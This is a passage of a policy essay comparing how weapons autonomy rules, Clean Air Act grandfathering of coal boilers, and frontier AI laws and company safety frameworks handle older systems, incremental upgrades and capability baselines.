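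Phalanx and Aegis therefore stay exempt as long as their intended use is still supervised local defence. The exemption has no condition about algorithms. Suppose the Navy replaced Phalanx's fixed checks on speed and course with a neural network that sorted radar returns into threats and non-threats. Nobody could read the new rules as they could the old ones, but the gun would still be defending its ship against missiles, so it would still be exempt from the senior review.

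As a result, senior officials may have to re-examine a weapon when its algorithms change, but the same change to an exempt weapon does not require an examination, even though those officials have never examined it.

The Pentagon could answer that it exempts a role, which stays the same whatever software performs it, and that exempt weapons must still pass tests. Changes made after a weapon's first operational tests require "appropriate" testing to check that they have not degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's testing office can order extra tests for any new operating state, and the military services must have lawyers review modifications. If the weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

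These safeguards are real, and they may be enough for a modest upgrade. But checking that safety features are no worse than before works less well when the upgrade introduces a new way to fail, because there is nothing in the old version to compare it with. The duty to document why a weapon is exempt may also not help, because the directive ties it to formal development and fielding, and a software patch for a gun already at sea might not clearly count as either.

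The rules would treat some imaginary upgrades as follows.

| Upgrade | New senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gets a neural network in place of its fixed checks | No | Its use stays the same |
| Phalanx starts picking small boats by itself | Unclear | A boat is equipment, but the attack must be "time-critical" or massed |
| Phalanx starts firing at swimmers | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment |
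| An approved attack drone gets new recognition software | Depends | The change must be substantial and outside the earlier approval |
| A homing missile starts picking its own radars | Yes | It becomes autonomous and fits no exemption |

The boats are an unclear case because they are much slower than missiles. A boat travelling at 40 knots would take more than a minute to cross the gun's range, which a missile crosses in seconds. A sailor would probably have time to approve a shot at one boat, but perhaps not to approve shots at twenty.

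The Aegis base in Romania is similarly hard to describe as "local" defence of an installation, because it protects whole countries. The base doesn't need the exemption if its crew must approve each launch. Otherwise, since no weapon had needed a review by 2019, somebody must have read the exemption generously or found another reason to skip the review.

### The Geneva draft's "significant impact"

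Under the December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS, states should review any change to existing LAWS that has "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This provision has no exception for defensive weapons. If Phalanx counts as a LAWS, replacing its fixed checks with a neural network would call for a review.

This paragraph covers more upgrades than the American rule but is less demanding. It is a recommendation, and the review concerns only whether the weapon complies with the laws of war, so an unreliable weapon can pass. Each state would examine its own upgrades, and the draft only encourages states to share how they conduct legal reviews.

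The two rules also treat a series of small changes differently. The draft refers to modifications with a significant impact, so a state could make ten changes in a row and argue that none was significant. The directive compares the new version with the one that officials approved, so small changes can add up to a substantial difference. Exempt weapons have no approved version to compare against, so small changes to them never add up in this way unless the weapon's use changes.

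The Geneva draft does cover weapons that change themselves. Under it, states should ensure that a LAWS cannot significantly alter its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during a mission. The directive requires tests for unexpected behaviour but does not rule out such learning. According to the ICRC, by July 2026 the draft also included requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Explainability might be harder to achieve with a neural network than with the fixed rules it replaced.

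Sometimes a weapon's surroundings change while the weapon stays the same, as when Patriot crews had to operate among many friendly aircraft in 2003. The draft's paragraph on modifications would not apply because nobody had modified the weapon. The directive covers this case better because it requires the military services to watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more tests.

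### How old power plants avoided new standards

Exempting old things from new rules is also common outside weapons, and lawyers and economists have studied the consequences. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that American law treats old and new dangers differently. An agency regulates old dangers by setting standards, but it has to show that the danger is significant, and the law usually limits the costs it can impose. With new dangers, the agency screens products before they are introduced. Whoever wants to introduce one must first pay for the evidence that it is safe, and is refused approval if the evidence is inconclusive.

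The Pentagon's senior review is a form of screening, and the exemption for Phalanx resembles one that Huber describes in American food law. That law requires approval for new additives but exempts substances "generally recognized as safe", many of which were already familiar when regulators asked scientists about them in the late 1950s.

Huber thought the main reason for the difference was political. People who pay to clean up an old danger know they are paying, but people who would have benefited from a rejected new product often never find out. Huber feared that this would keep old hazards in place and shut out safer replacements. The United States later had a similar worry about old "dumb" weapons.

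The best evidence comes from coal power. In 1977 Congress created New Source Review, a permit process under the Clean Air Act that in effect forced new coal boilers to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Existing boilers did not need scrubbers until their owners substantially modified them. According to Hsu (2006), the reasons offered at the time were that changing the rules suddenly would be unfair to owners and discourage investment, and that scrubbers were cheaper to install during construction.

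Legislators expected the old boilers to wear out within about 30 years, but more than 40% of those active in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022). The paper compares exempt boilers with regulated ones, accounting for the boilers' characteristics and other pollution rules. An exempt boiler was 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year. Because few boilers close in any one year, that difference amounted to an 84% cut in the average chance of retirement. Exempt boilers also ran for about 787 more hours a year, or roughly a month.

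In 1998, the exempt boilers that Bialek and colleagues studied emitted 5.2 million tons of sulphur dioxide, an estimated 1.6 million tons more than they would have without the exemption. By a rough calculation, the extra pollution caused $65 billion in damage that year. The comparison is imperfect because old and new boilers differ in many ways, but the effects are large and in the direction that theory predicts. The effects were smaller in states with strict sulphur rules of their own.

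Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, explain why upgrades matter so much to this result. An exemption already gives owners a reason to keep an old plant open, and a stronger one if they can modernise the plant without meeting the new standards, because they get some of the benefits of a new plant without the costs.

### What counted as a modification

Under the Clean Air Act, a plant counts as modified if a physical change increases its pollution. But the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted routine maintenance, repair and replacement, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. Owners could then argue that replacing a worn part was routine, and over time they could replace a great many parts.

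From 2002 the Bush administration widened the exception. One of its rules would have treated a replacement as routine if it cost no more than a fifth of the unit's value, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2006. Nash and Revesz accept that the wider policy encouraged some useful modernisation, but argue that it discouraged other improvements by giving owners less reason to replace an old plant altogether.

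Even the meaning of "increase" was in dispute. Duke Energy rebuilt parts of its old boilers so they could run for more hours. The company argued that this was not a modification because the boilers polluted no more per hour, although they could pollute more per year. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that the EPA did not have to use the hourly measure. *Bringing New Source Review Back* (Rabinowitsh 2008) treats the decision as a disguised attack on the exemption for old coal plants.

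The dispute was still going on in July 2026, when a federal appeals court upheld an EPA rule for deciding which modifications trigger review. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process* reports that environmental groups had challenged the rule. Guillén's *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy* (2026) reports that the court left room for lawsuits over individual cases. Nearly half a century of regulation had not settled the difference between repairing a boiler and rebuilding it, even though regulators can measure emissions. The terms "substantially differ" and "significant impact" are vaguer, and the evidence about a weapon is usually secret.

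A dispute over Harpy drones also concerned the difference between maintenance and an upgrade. China had bought the drones in the 1990s and sent some back to Israel in 2004 for work. American officials objected because they believed Israel was upgrading them, while Israeli officials described the work as routine maintenance. Israel returned the drones to China the following year, reportedly without an upgrade.

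### Whether weapons show the same incentive

There is no good evidence that autonomy rules have kept old weapons in service longer. Phalanx has lasted 46 years, but so have many weapons that gain nothing from such rules. The US Air Force still flies B-52 bombers it received in the early 1960s. Armed forces keep old equipment because replacing it is expensive and they already have the spare parts and trained crews.

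There are also two reasons to expect a weaker effect than in coal power. One is that the senior review is less burdensome than the rules for new coal boilers were. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million to install, according to EPA estimates that Bialek and colleagues cite, and permits for new coal boilers took an average of 16 months between 2002 and 2014. The senior review takes officials' time and may delay a programme, but it does not require every new weapon to carry expensive equipment.

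The other reason is that the American exemptions mostly depend on a weapon's type rather than its age. Replacing an old boiler with a new one meant giving up an advantage, but the Navy would still have an exemption if it scrapped Phalanx and bought a new close-in gun.

An exemption by type gives designers a different incentive, to make new weapons fit the type. A company might present an attacking weapon as a defensive one, or keep an operator nominally in charge of a weapon that fires too fast to supervise. The Kargu-2's maker changed its description of the drone, but it did so after bad publicity, and no exemption was at stake. Makers of weapons that have already passed a review probably have the strongest incentive to avoid a new one, since they could keep each upgrade just short of a substantial difference.

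Nobody outside the Pentagon can check whether this happens. A study like the one on boilers would need a list of which weapons were exempt and which were reviewed, with the date of each upgrade and what it changed. The records of why weapons qualified for an exemption would be a start, but the Pentagon has not published them.

A stricter trigger for review would have drawbacks too. In Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation*, the economist Robert Stavins describes how power companies put off maintenance because it might bring their plants under the new standards. If every software change to an exempt weapon needed review by three senior officials, programme managers might also put off changes, including those that make the weapon safer. A patch that stops software from mistaking friendly jets for missiles should not have to wait for that review.

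## How frontier AI laws treat models that already exist

AI developers often release several versions of a model in a year, so a law on AI has to deal with older products and upgrades almost as soon as it takes effect. The main laws on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, set their thresholds by the amount of computation used in training. Their exemptions for older models are narrower than most of the weapons exemptions. The European Union gave older general-purpose models two extra years to comply, and California and New York wrote no general exemption for them. The laws have larger gaps in how they treat modified models and models that become dangerous while staying below the threshold. None of these laws mentions weapons, so the comparisons with weapons rules here are inferences from how the rules work.

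### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Training a model means running it on large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP.

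The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the EU's executive interprets the AI Act. They use training compute as a proxy for a model's generality and capabilities, mainly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and increasing either tends to make models more capable. The Commission thought it was not feasible to list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. It accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy", but considers it the best option for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

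### The lines in force

| Law | Line | Who has the fullest duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Any provider, whatever its revenue | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

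The AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, and providers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties.

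California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A developer that exceeds the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million must still report safety incidents and publish a shorter transparency report.

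New York first proposed a test that combined 10^26 operations with more than $100 million in compute costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopted California's definition of a covered model instead. The governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

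None of the weapons exemptions has a counterpart to the revenue test, because they depend on the weapon or its use rather than its owner's wealth. California's legislators reasonably wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but a company's small size doesn't make its model safer. The test probably exempts few developers while such large training runs are expensive, and it will matter more as computing gets cheaper.

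No federal statute sets a compute threshold, but the federal government may yet remove the thresholds in state laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also override them, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Neither draft seems to have become law by early December.

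If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing the duties they impose, frontier models could end up in a similar position to sea mines. The Pentagon excludes sea mines from its autonomy policy, even though the two modern mine treaties do not cover them either.

### Models released before the rules applied

Providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law delays the obligations for these models rather than exempting them, much as the 1996 mines protocol gave states nine years to bring older mines up to its self-destruction standard. But states that used the protocol's delay had to minimise their use of those mines, while AI providers may sell older models as widely as they like.

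Providers can also keep improving an existing model. The European Commission's guidelines count everything the same provider does to a model after the start of its "large pre-training run", in which it learns its general abilities, as part of that model's lifecycle. The two-year delay applies to the entire lifecycle. On that reading, a provider could train a July 2025 model much further in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply. Only a new pre-training run would clearly produce a new model with immediate duties.

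A small part of the relief is permanent. Providers of these older models do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn data if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify the resulting gap in compliance. Similarly, the mines protocol never required serial numbers on mines made before it took effect. In both cases, the drafters accepted that nobody could reasonably redo the original production.

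Providers of models released after 2 August 2025 had to comply immediately, although the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026.

The EU is more lenient toward older high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or credit scoring. The AI Act applies to such a system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. This grandfathering has no end date for systems that private companies use, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed. The Act's prohibitions apply to both old and new systems.

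In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. For sensitive uses such as hiring, it postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delays also enlarge the permanent exemption for older systems, because every system that reaches the market before the new dates counts as one.

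The Omnibus also clarified that if a company lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards without extra duties, as long as the design stays the same. Under this rule, which the EU calls a "grace period", a company that sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 could still sell that program to private employers in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

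New copies of an old system therefore qualify, as they do when the Pentagon exempts a type of weapon. The Pentagon's exemptions also cover new designs, whereas a hiring program first sold after the deadline must comply with the AI Act. The EU exemption gives sellers a reason to keep an old design, much as the Clean Air Act gave power companies a reason to keep old boilers. But software is hard to keep unchanged, because many programs depend on a general-purpose model that another company updates. It is unclear how many small updates to that model would amount to a significant change in the program's design.

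The Omnibus kept the 2027 date for older general-purpose models. It created one short delay, for systems that generate synthetic text, images, sound or video and were on the market before August. It gave their providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as artificial.

California's law has no special rule for earlier models. Anyone who "has trained" a frontier model is a frontier developer, no matter when the training took place, and a large developer's safety framework must cover its older frontier models too. But the transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, so a model released in 2025 doesn't need one in its original form. The developer must still report incidents that involve that model.

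California never requires a report for an existing frontier model that stays unchanged, though other parts of the law still apply to it. The Pentagon treats Phalanx similarly, counting it as autonomous but excusing it from the senior review. However, the Pentagon would also excuse a new gun in the same role, whereas California requires a report for every new frontier model.

New York uses the same trigger for its reports, but section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a duty that covers older models directly. From January, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. "Operate" covers a model that has been running for years, and the section gives older models no delay or exemption. The duty is light, however. The statement identifies the company's owners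 and contacts but includes no safety tests, and the developer renews it every two years.

### When a modified model has a new provider

Many companies take a model that another company has trained and train it further. The AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider in its own right. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it does so only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances.

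The threshold is a fraction because training a large model on the same extra data takes more compute than training a small one. If the threshold were a fixed number, people could change small models drastically without reaching it.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and published that figure. One third of that figure is 10^25 FLOP. The table shows what happens when the developer or others add 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of further training in different ways.

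| Who trains the model further | Compute added | Share of the original | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original developer | 1.8 × 10^25 | 60% | The same model, with the same provider |
| One other company, all at once | 1.8 × 10^25 | 60% | The company becomes a provider, with systemic-risk duties |
| Three other companies in turn, each building on the last version | 6 × 10^24 each | 20% each | None of the three reaches the indicative line |

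The guidelines have no rule for adding up the compute that successive companies use to modify a model. One could argue that the second company's "original" is the version it received, which would raise the threshold to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to make that version. The Commission could still decide that the last company is a provider, because the guidelines are not binding and the underlying test is whether the modification made a significant difference, but its own compute threshold would not support that decision. The guidelines also do not settle whether three changes by one company would count as one modification.

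The answer changes if the three companies do not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. The guidelines then use the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 instead, a third of which is about 3.3 × 10^24. Each company used 6 × 10^24, so all three would become providers. Their duties would depend on how much the original developer had disclosed.

A second gap appears near the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the second company added less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the indicative test. If the original developer had done the same extra training, it would have had to notify the Commission. It is unclear which company would have the systemic-risk duties for the modified version.

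California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and it counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A single developer therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its training into stages. The wording is less clear when two developers each do part of the training, because the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. If each uses 6 × 10^25 operations, the finished model exceeds the threshold, but arguably neither company is a frontier developer.

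The law also leaves much of the judgment about modifications to the developer. A large developer must describe in its framework how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The public can at least read that test, whereas the Pentagon does not publish the approvals it compares upgraded weapons against.

A series of small changes may never trigger the Commission's rule for outside modifiers, a weakness it shares with the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons. Unlike the draft, the rule sets a numerical threshold, so two companies looking at the same facts should reach the same answer. But the threshold measures training compute, and a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards. A company can also make a model considerably more capable without further training, by connecting it to new tools or letting it reason for longer before it answers.

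### Whether compute tracks the danger

Training compute is a better proxy for danger than the four-kilogram limit in the cluster munitions treaty, because it contributes directly to what a model can do. But it is harder for outsiders to verify than a submunition's weight, because the records of a training run belong to the developer. The EU also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a provider could honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.17 × 10^25.

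The exact numbers are also partly a choice about whom to regulate. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP as the indicative threshold for general-purpose models. After consultation, the Commission raised it to 10^23 because the smaller models among its reference examples came from academic and other non-commercial researchers, and it did not consider them representative of the models the Act should cover. Similarly, the weight and number limits for cluster munitions exempted the shells that the negotiating countries wanted to keep. The Commission's choice was probably harmless, but it did not show that models become general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP.

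A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. When the guidelines appeared, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The website Tech Jacks Solutions gives a count of more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in May 2026, which it attributes to Epoch AI. That count is best read as a minimum, since more models have come out since then. Counts above 10^26 FLOP are even less certain, because leading developers often do not disclose their training compute.

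So the EU's threshold now covers many models that are no longer among the most advanced. Covering them still makes some sense, because a model that could help someone attack a power grid last year can still do so this year, even if newer models do it better.

The opposite error is more serious, because models below the compute threshold can have dangerous abilities. Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a given ability, which is one of the reasons the European Commission gives for adjusting the threshold over time.

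How soon the threshold goes out of date depends on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. If it fell tenfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 a year from now. If it fell threefold a year, the same drop would take just over two years. Even the slower rate would be fast for legislation. At that rate, the EU's two-year delay for older models would last almost as long as an ability takes to drop from California's threshold (10^26) to the EU's (10^25).

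Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, makes the problem worse. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the training data, unless the data is public, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose training the larger model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, generating the private training data took 10^24 and training the smaller model took 4 × 10^24. The smaller model would count as 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold, even if it had learned much of what made the larger one dangerous.

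An earlier New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, defined "knowledge distillation" as training a smaller model with capabilities similar or equivalent to those of a larger one. The amended law omits this definition.

### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers know before training starts whether a model will cross it, because they have to reserve chips and plan large runs well in advance. The AI Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, which may be long before training ends. A capability test would come later, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

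A quick first filter can be crude if its mistakes are easy to correct. If a harmless model is counted as dangerous, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, and the EU lets providers contest the result. The EU guidelines also recognise exceptions around the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. For example, a chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a general-purpose model, while a model trained with less than 10^23 can be one if it is unusually versatile.

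Missing a dangerous model is harder to correct. The EU has the better design for this because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. The cluster munitions treaty gives nobody a comparable power over a weapon that meets its five criteria for exemption. California's law also lacks such a power and only encourages developers to report incidents with models below its threshold, although the legislature found that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need another law.

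The Commission can change the EU's threshold through secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria favour keeping a compute test.

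The review's stated aim is for the definition to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If legislators raised the threshold to 10^27 to achieve this, they would exempt every model between the old threshold and the new one, including models that the law had covered since their release. Unlike grandfathering, a rising threshold would exempt older models because newer ones had overtaken them, even if the older ones were no less dangerous than before.

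## Capability thresholds and the baseline they are measured against

Compute thresholds are based on the computing power used to train a model. Frontier AI companies have also set their own capability thresholds, based on what a model can do in a dangerous domain such as biology or hacking. Many of these thresholds count only the danger that a model adds, so the company has to choose a baseline, meaning the tools or models it treats as already available. This choice can change the assessment, since a model may seem dangerous compared with the internet of 2021 but not compared with a rival's model from last month.

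*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies. They include the makers of the leading public models: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind. The companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them. OpenAI and Anthropic handle at least some of their legal duties in separate documents. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's own thresholds do not depend on the compute thresholds in law.

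### From a threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its capability thresholds on descriptions of how a severe harm could happen. A harm counts as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In one scenario, someone with basic scientific training uses a model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI sets the threshold at the ability that would make this much more likely.

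Next, OpenAI tests the model, and its biological tests cover five stages of an attack, from the idea to the release of the agent. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker might get round the refusals. They run automated tests first, and each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials. The scores alone do not determine whether the model has crossed the threshold, because the group also uses "holistic judgment".

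If the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it looks at the safeguards. These may include training the model to refuse, watching for misuse, limiting who gets access and protecting the model from theft. The group recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can reject the group's advice.

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development too.

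Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a similar process but adds a margin for error. For each "critical capability level", the company sets a lower alert threshold to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. In April 2026 it also added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relies less on fixed tests. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks that explains whether it thinks the models have crossed its thresholds and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic had earlier tried to keep a sixfold safety margin between its models and the next threshold, but it dropped the number in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support it.

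All three companies have a threshold for biological or chemical weapons, and each fixes the baseline differently.

| Company | What the model must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (novel weapons) | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI (High level) | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
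| Google DeepMind (uplift level 1) | Help actors with low to medium resources, causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

Some thresholds have no baseline. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, for instance, depends on whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, regardless of whether another model could already do so.

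### Four models and a 30-point threshold

Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous laboratory task 5 percent of the time without AI. A company releases four models in a row, and with their help novices succeed 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the time, respectively. The company's rule requires new safeguards when a model raises the success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

| Model | Success rate | Rise over the previous model | Rise over the first model | Rise over no AI |
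|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | – | – | 15 points |
| Second | 40% | 20 points | 20 points | **35 points** |
| Third | 60% | 20 points | **40 points** | **55 points** |
| Fourth | 80% | 20 points | **60 points** | **75 points** |

No model crosses the threshold when each is compared with the previous model, even though the success rate has quadrupled. The third model crosses it when the baseline is the first model, and the second crosses it when the baseline is people without AI. Every column uses the same tests and the same 30-point rule.

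All three companies measure their weapons thresholds against fixed baselines rather than their own previous models, so gradual improvements add up. But some of their rules for when to reassess risk use a more recent comparison. Google DeepMind checks an updated model for meaningful new abilities relative to the last version that had a full assessment. Small updates therefore accumulate until the next assessment, as they do when the Pentagon compares an upgraded weapon with the version it approved. Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Four equal increases in capability might never trigger this extra analysis, though the regular reports would still cover all four models.

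Fixed baselines have drawbacks too. As models improve, nearly all of them will cross a threshold measured against a 2021 baseline, and the threshold will then stop distinguishing between them. The comparison also becomes harder to make. Researchers can take AI tools away from a control group, but by 2026 many volunteers have learned from such tools, and much of the web contains AI-written text. A company can also argue, with some reason, that holding back an ability doesn't protect anyone if every criminal already has it.

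The baseline can also determine whether a company tracks a danger at all. OpenAI tracks only risks that meet five criteria. One is that the risk is "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the harm at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, without specifying which ones, and that it would rely on its usage rules and on monitoring for influence operations. Leaving persuasion to these other measures resembles the decision to leave mines to their own treaties. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that even with warning, society could not cope with persuasion at the Critical level that OpenAI had once defined. Google DeepMind still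 has a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which it calls exploratory.

### When a rival has already released something similar

All three companies also allow for other developers' models when they decide which safeguards to apply.

OpenAI's clause lets it adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

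Google DeepMind sets fewer conditions. It may consider what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them, when deciding whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept weaker protection against theft for similar reasons. Google DeepMind therefore measures a model against a baseline without generative AI, but takes other companies' models into account when it judges the safeguards.

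Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Its board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from others. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

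A model stays above its threshold under these clauses. An OpenAI model would still count as High, but OpenAI could require less of it, just as Phalanx counts as an autonomous weapon but is exempt from the senior review.

Anthropic, which gives the fullest reasons, argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Google DeepMind similarly argues that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. The argument is strongest when a dangerous model is already free for anyone to use, because an attacker whom one company turns away can use that model instead.

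The critical news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked OpenAI's clause to commercial pressure to release models quickly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a partly favourable review, criticised OpenAI for not saying how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new tracked levels but criticised the reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

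Measuring each model against what is already publicly available can also hide the total increase. Suppose a rival releases a model with a 55 percent success rate just before the third model in the example. The third model now adds five points to what is publicly available, and the fourth adds 20. If the rival then releases a model that reaches 90 percent, that adds only ten. Each company can truthfully report that it added little, while together they have raised novices' success rate from 20 to 90 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent some of this, but only if OpenAI counts the combined effect of several such decisions and not just its own latest one.

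A second unsafe model can also make the first harder to deal with. A government or an embarrassed board might get a company to add safeguards while it is the only one offering a dangerous ability, but once three companies offer it, each can cite the other two as a reason not to. Bode and Watts made a similar argument about air defences, where years of loosely supervised use lowered the standard for new weapons.

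### Thresholds that companies crossed, moved or could not measure

In 2025, companies mostly acted before they knew whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could no longer rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, also as a precaution. This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the draft cluster munitions treaty put it on states that wanted an exemption.

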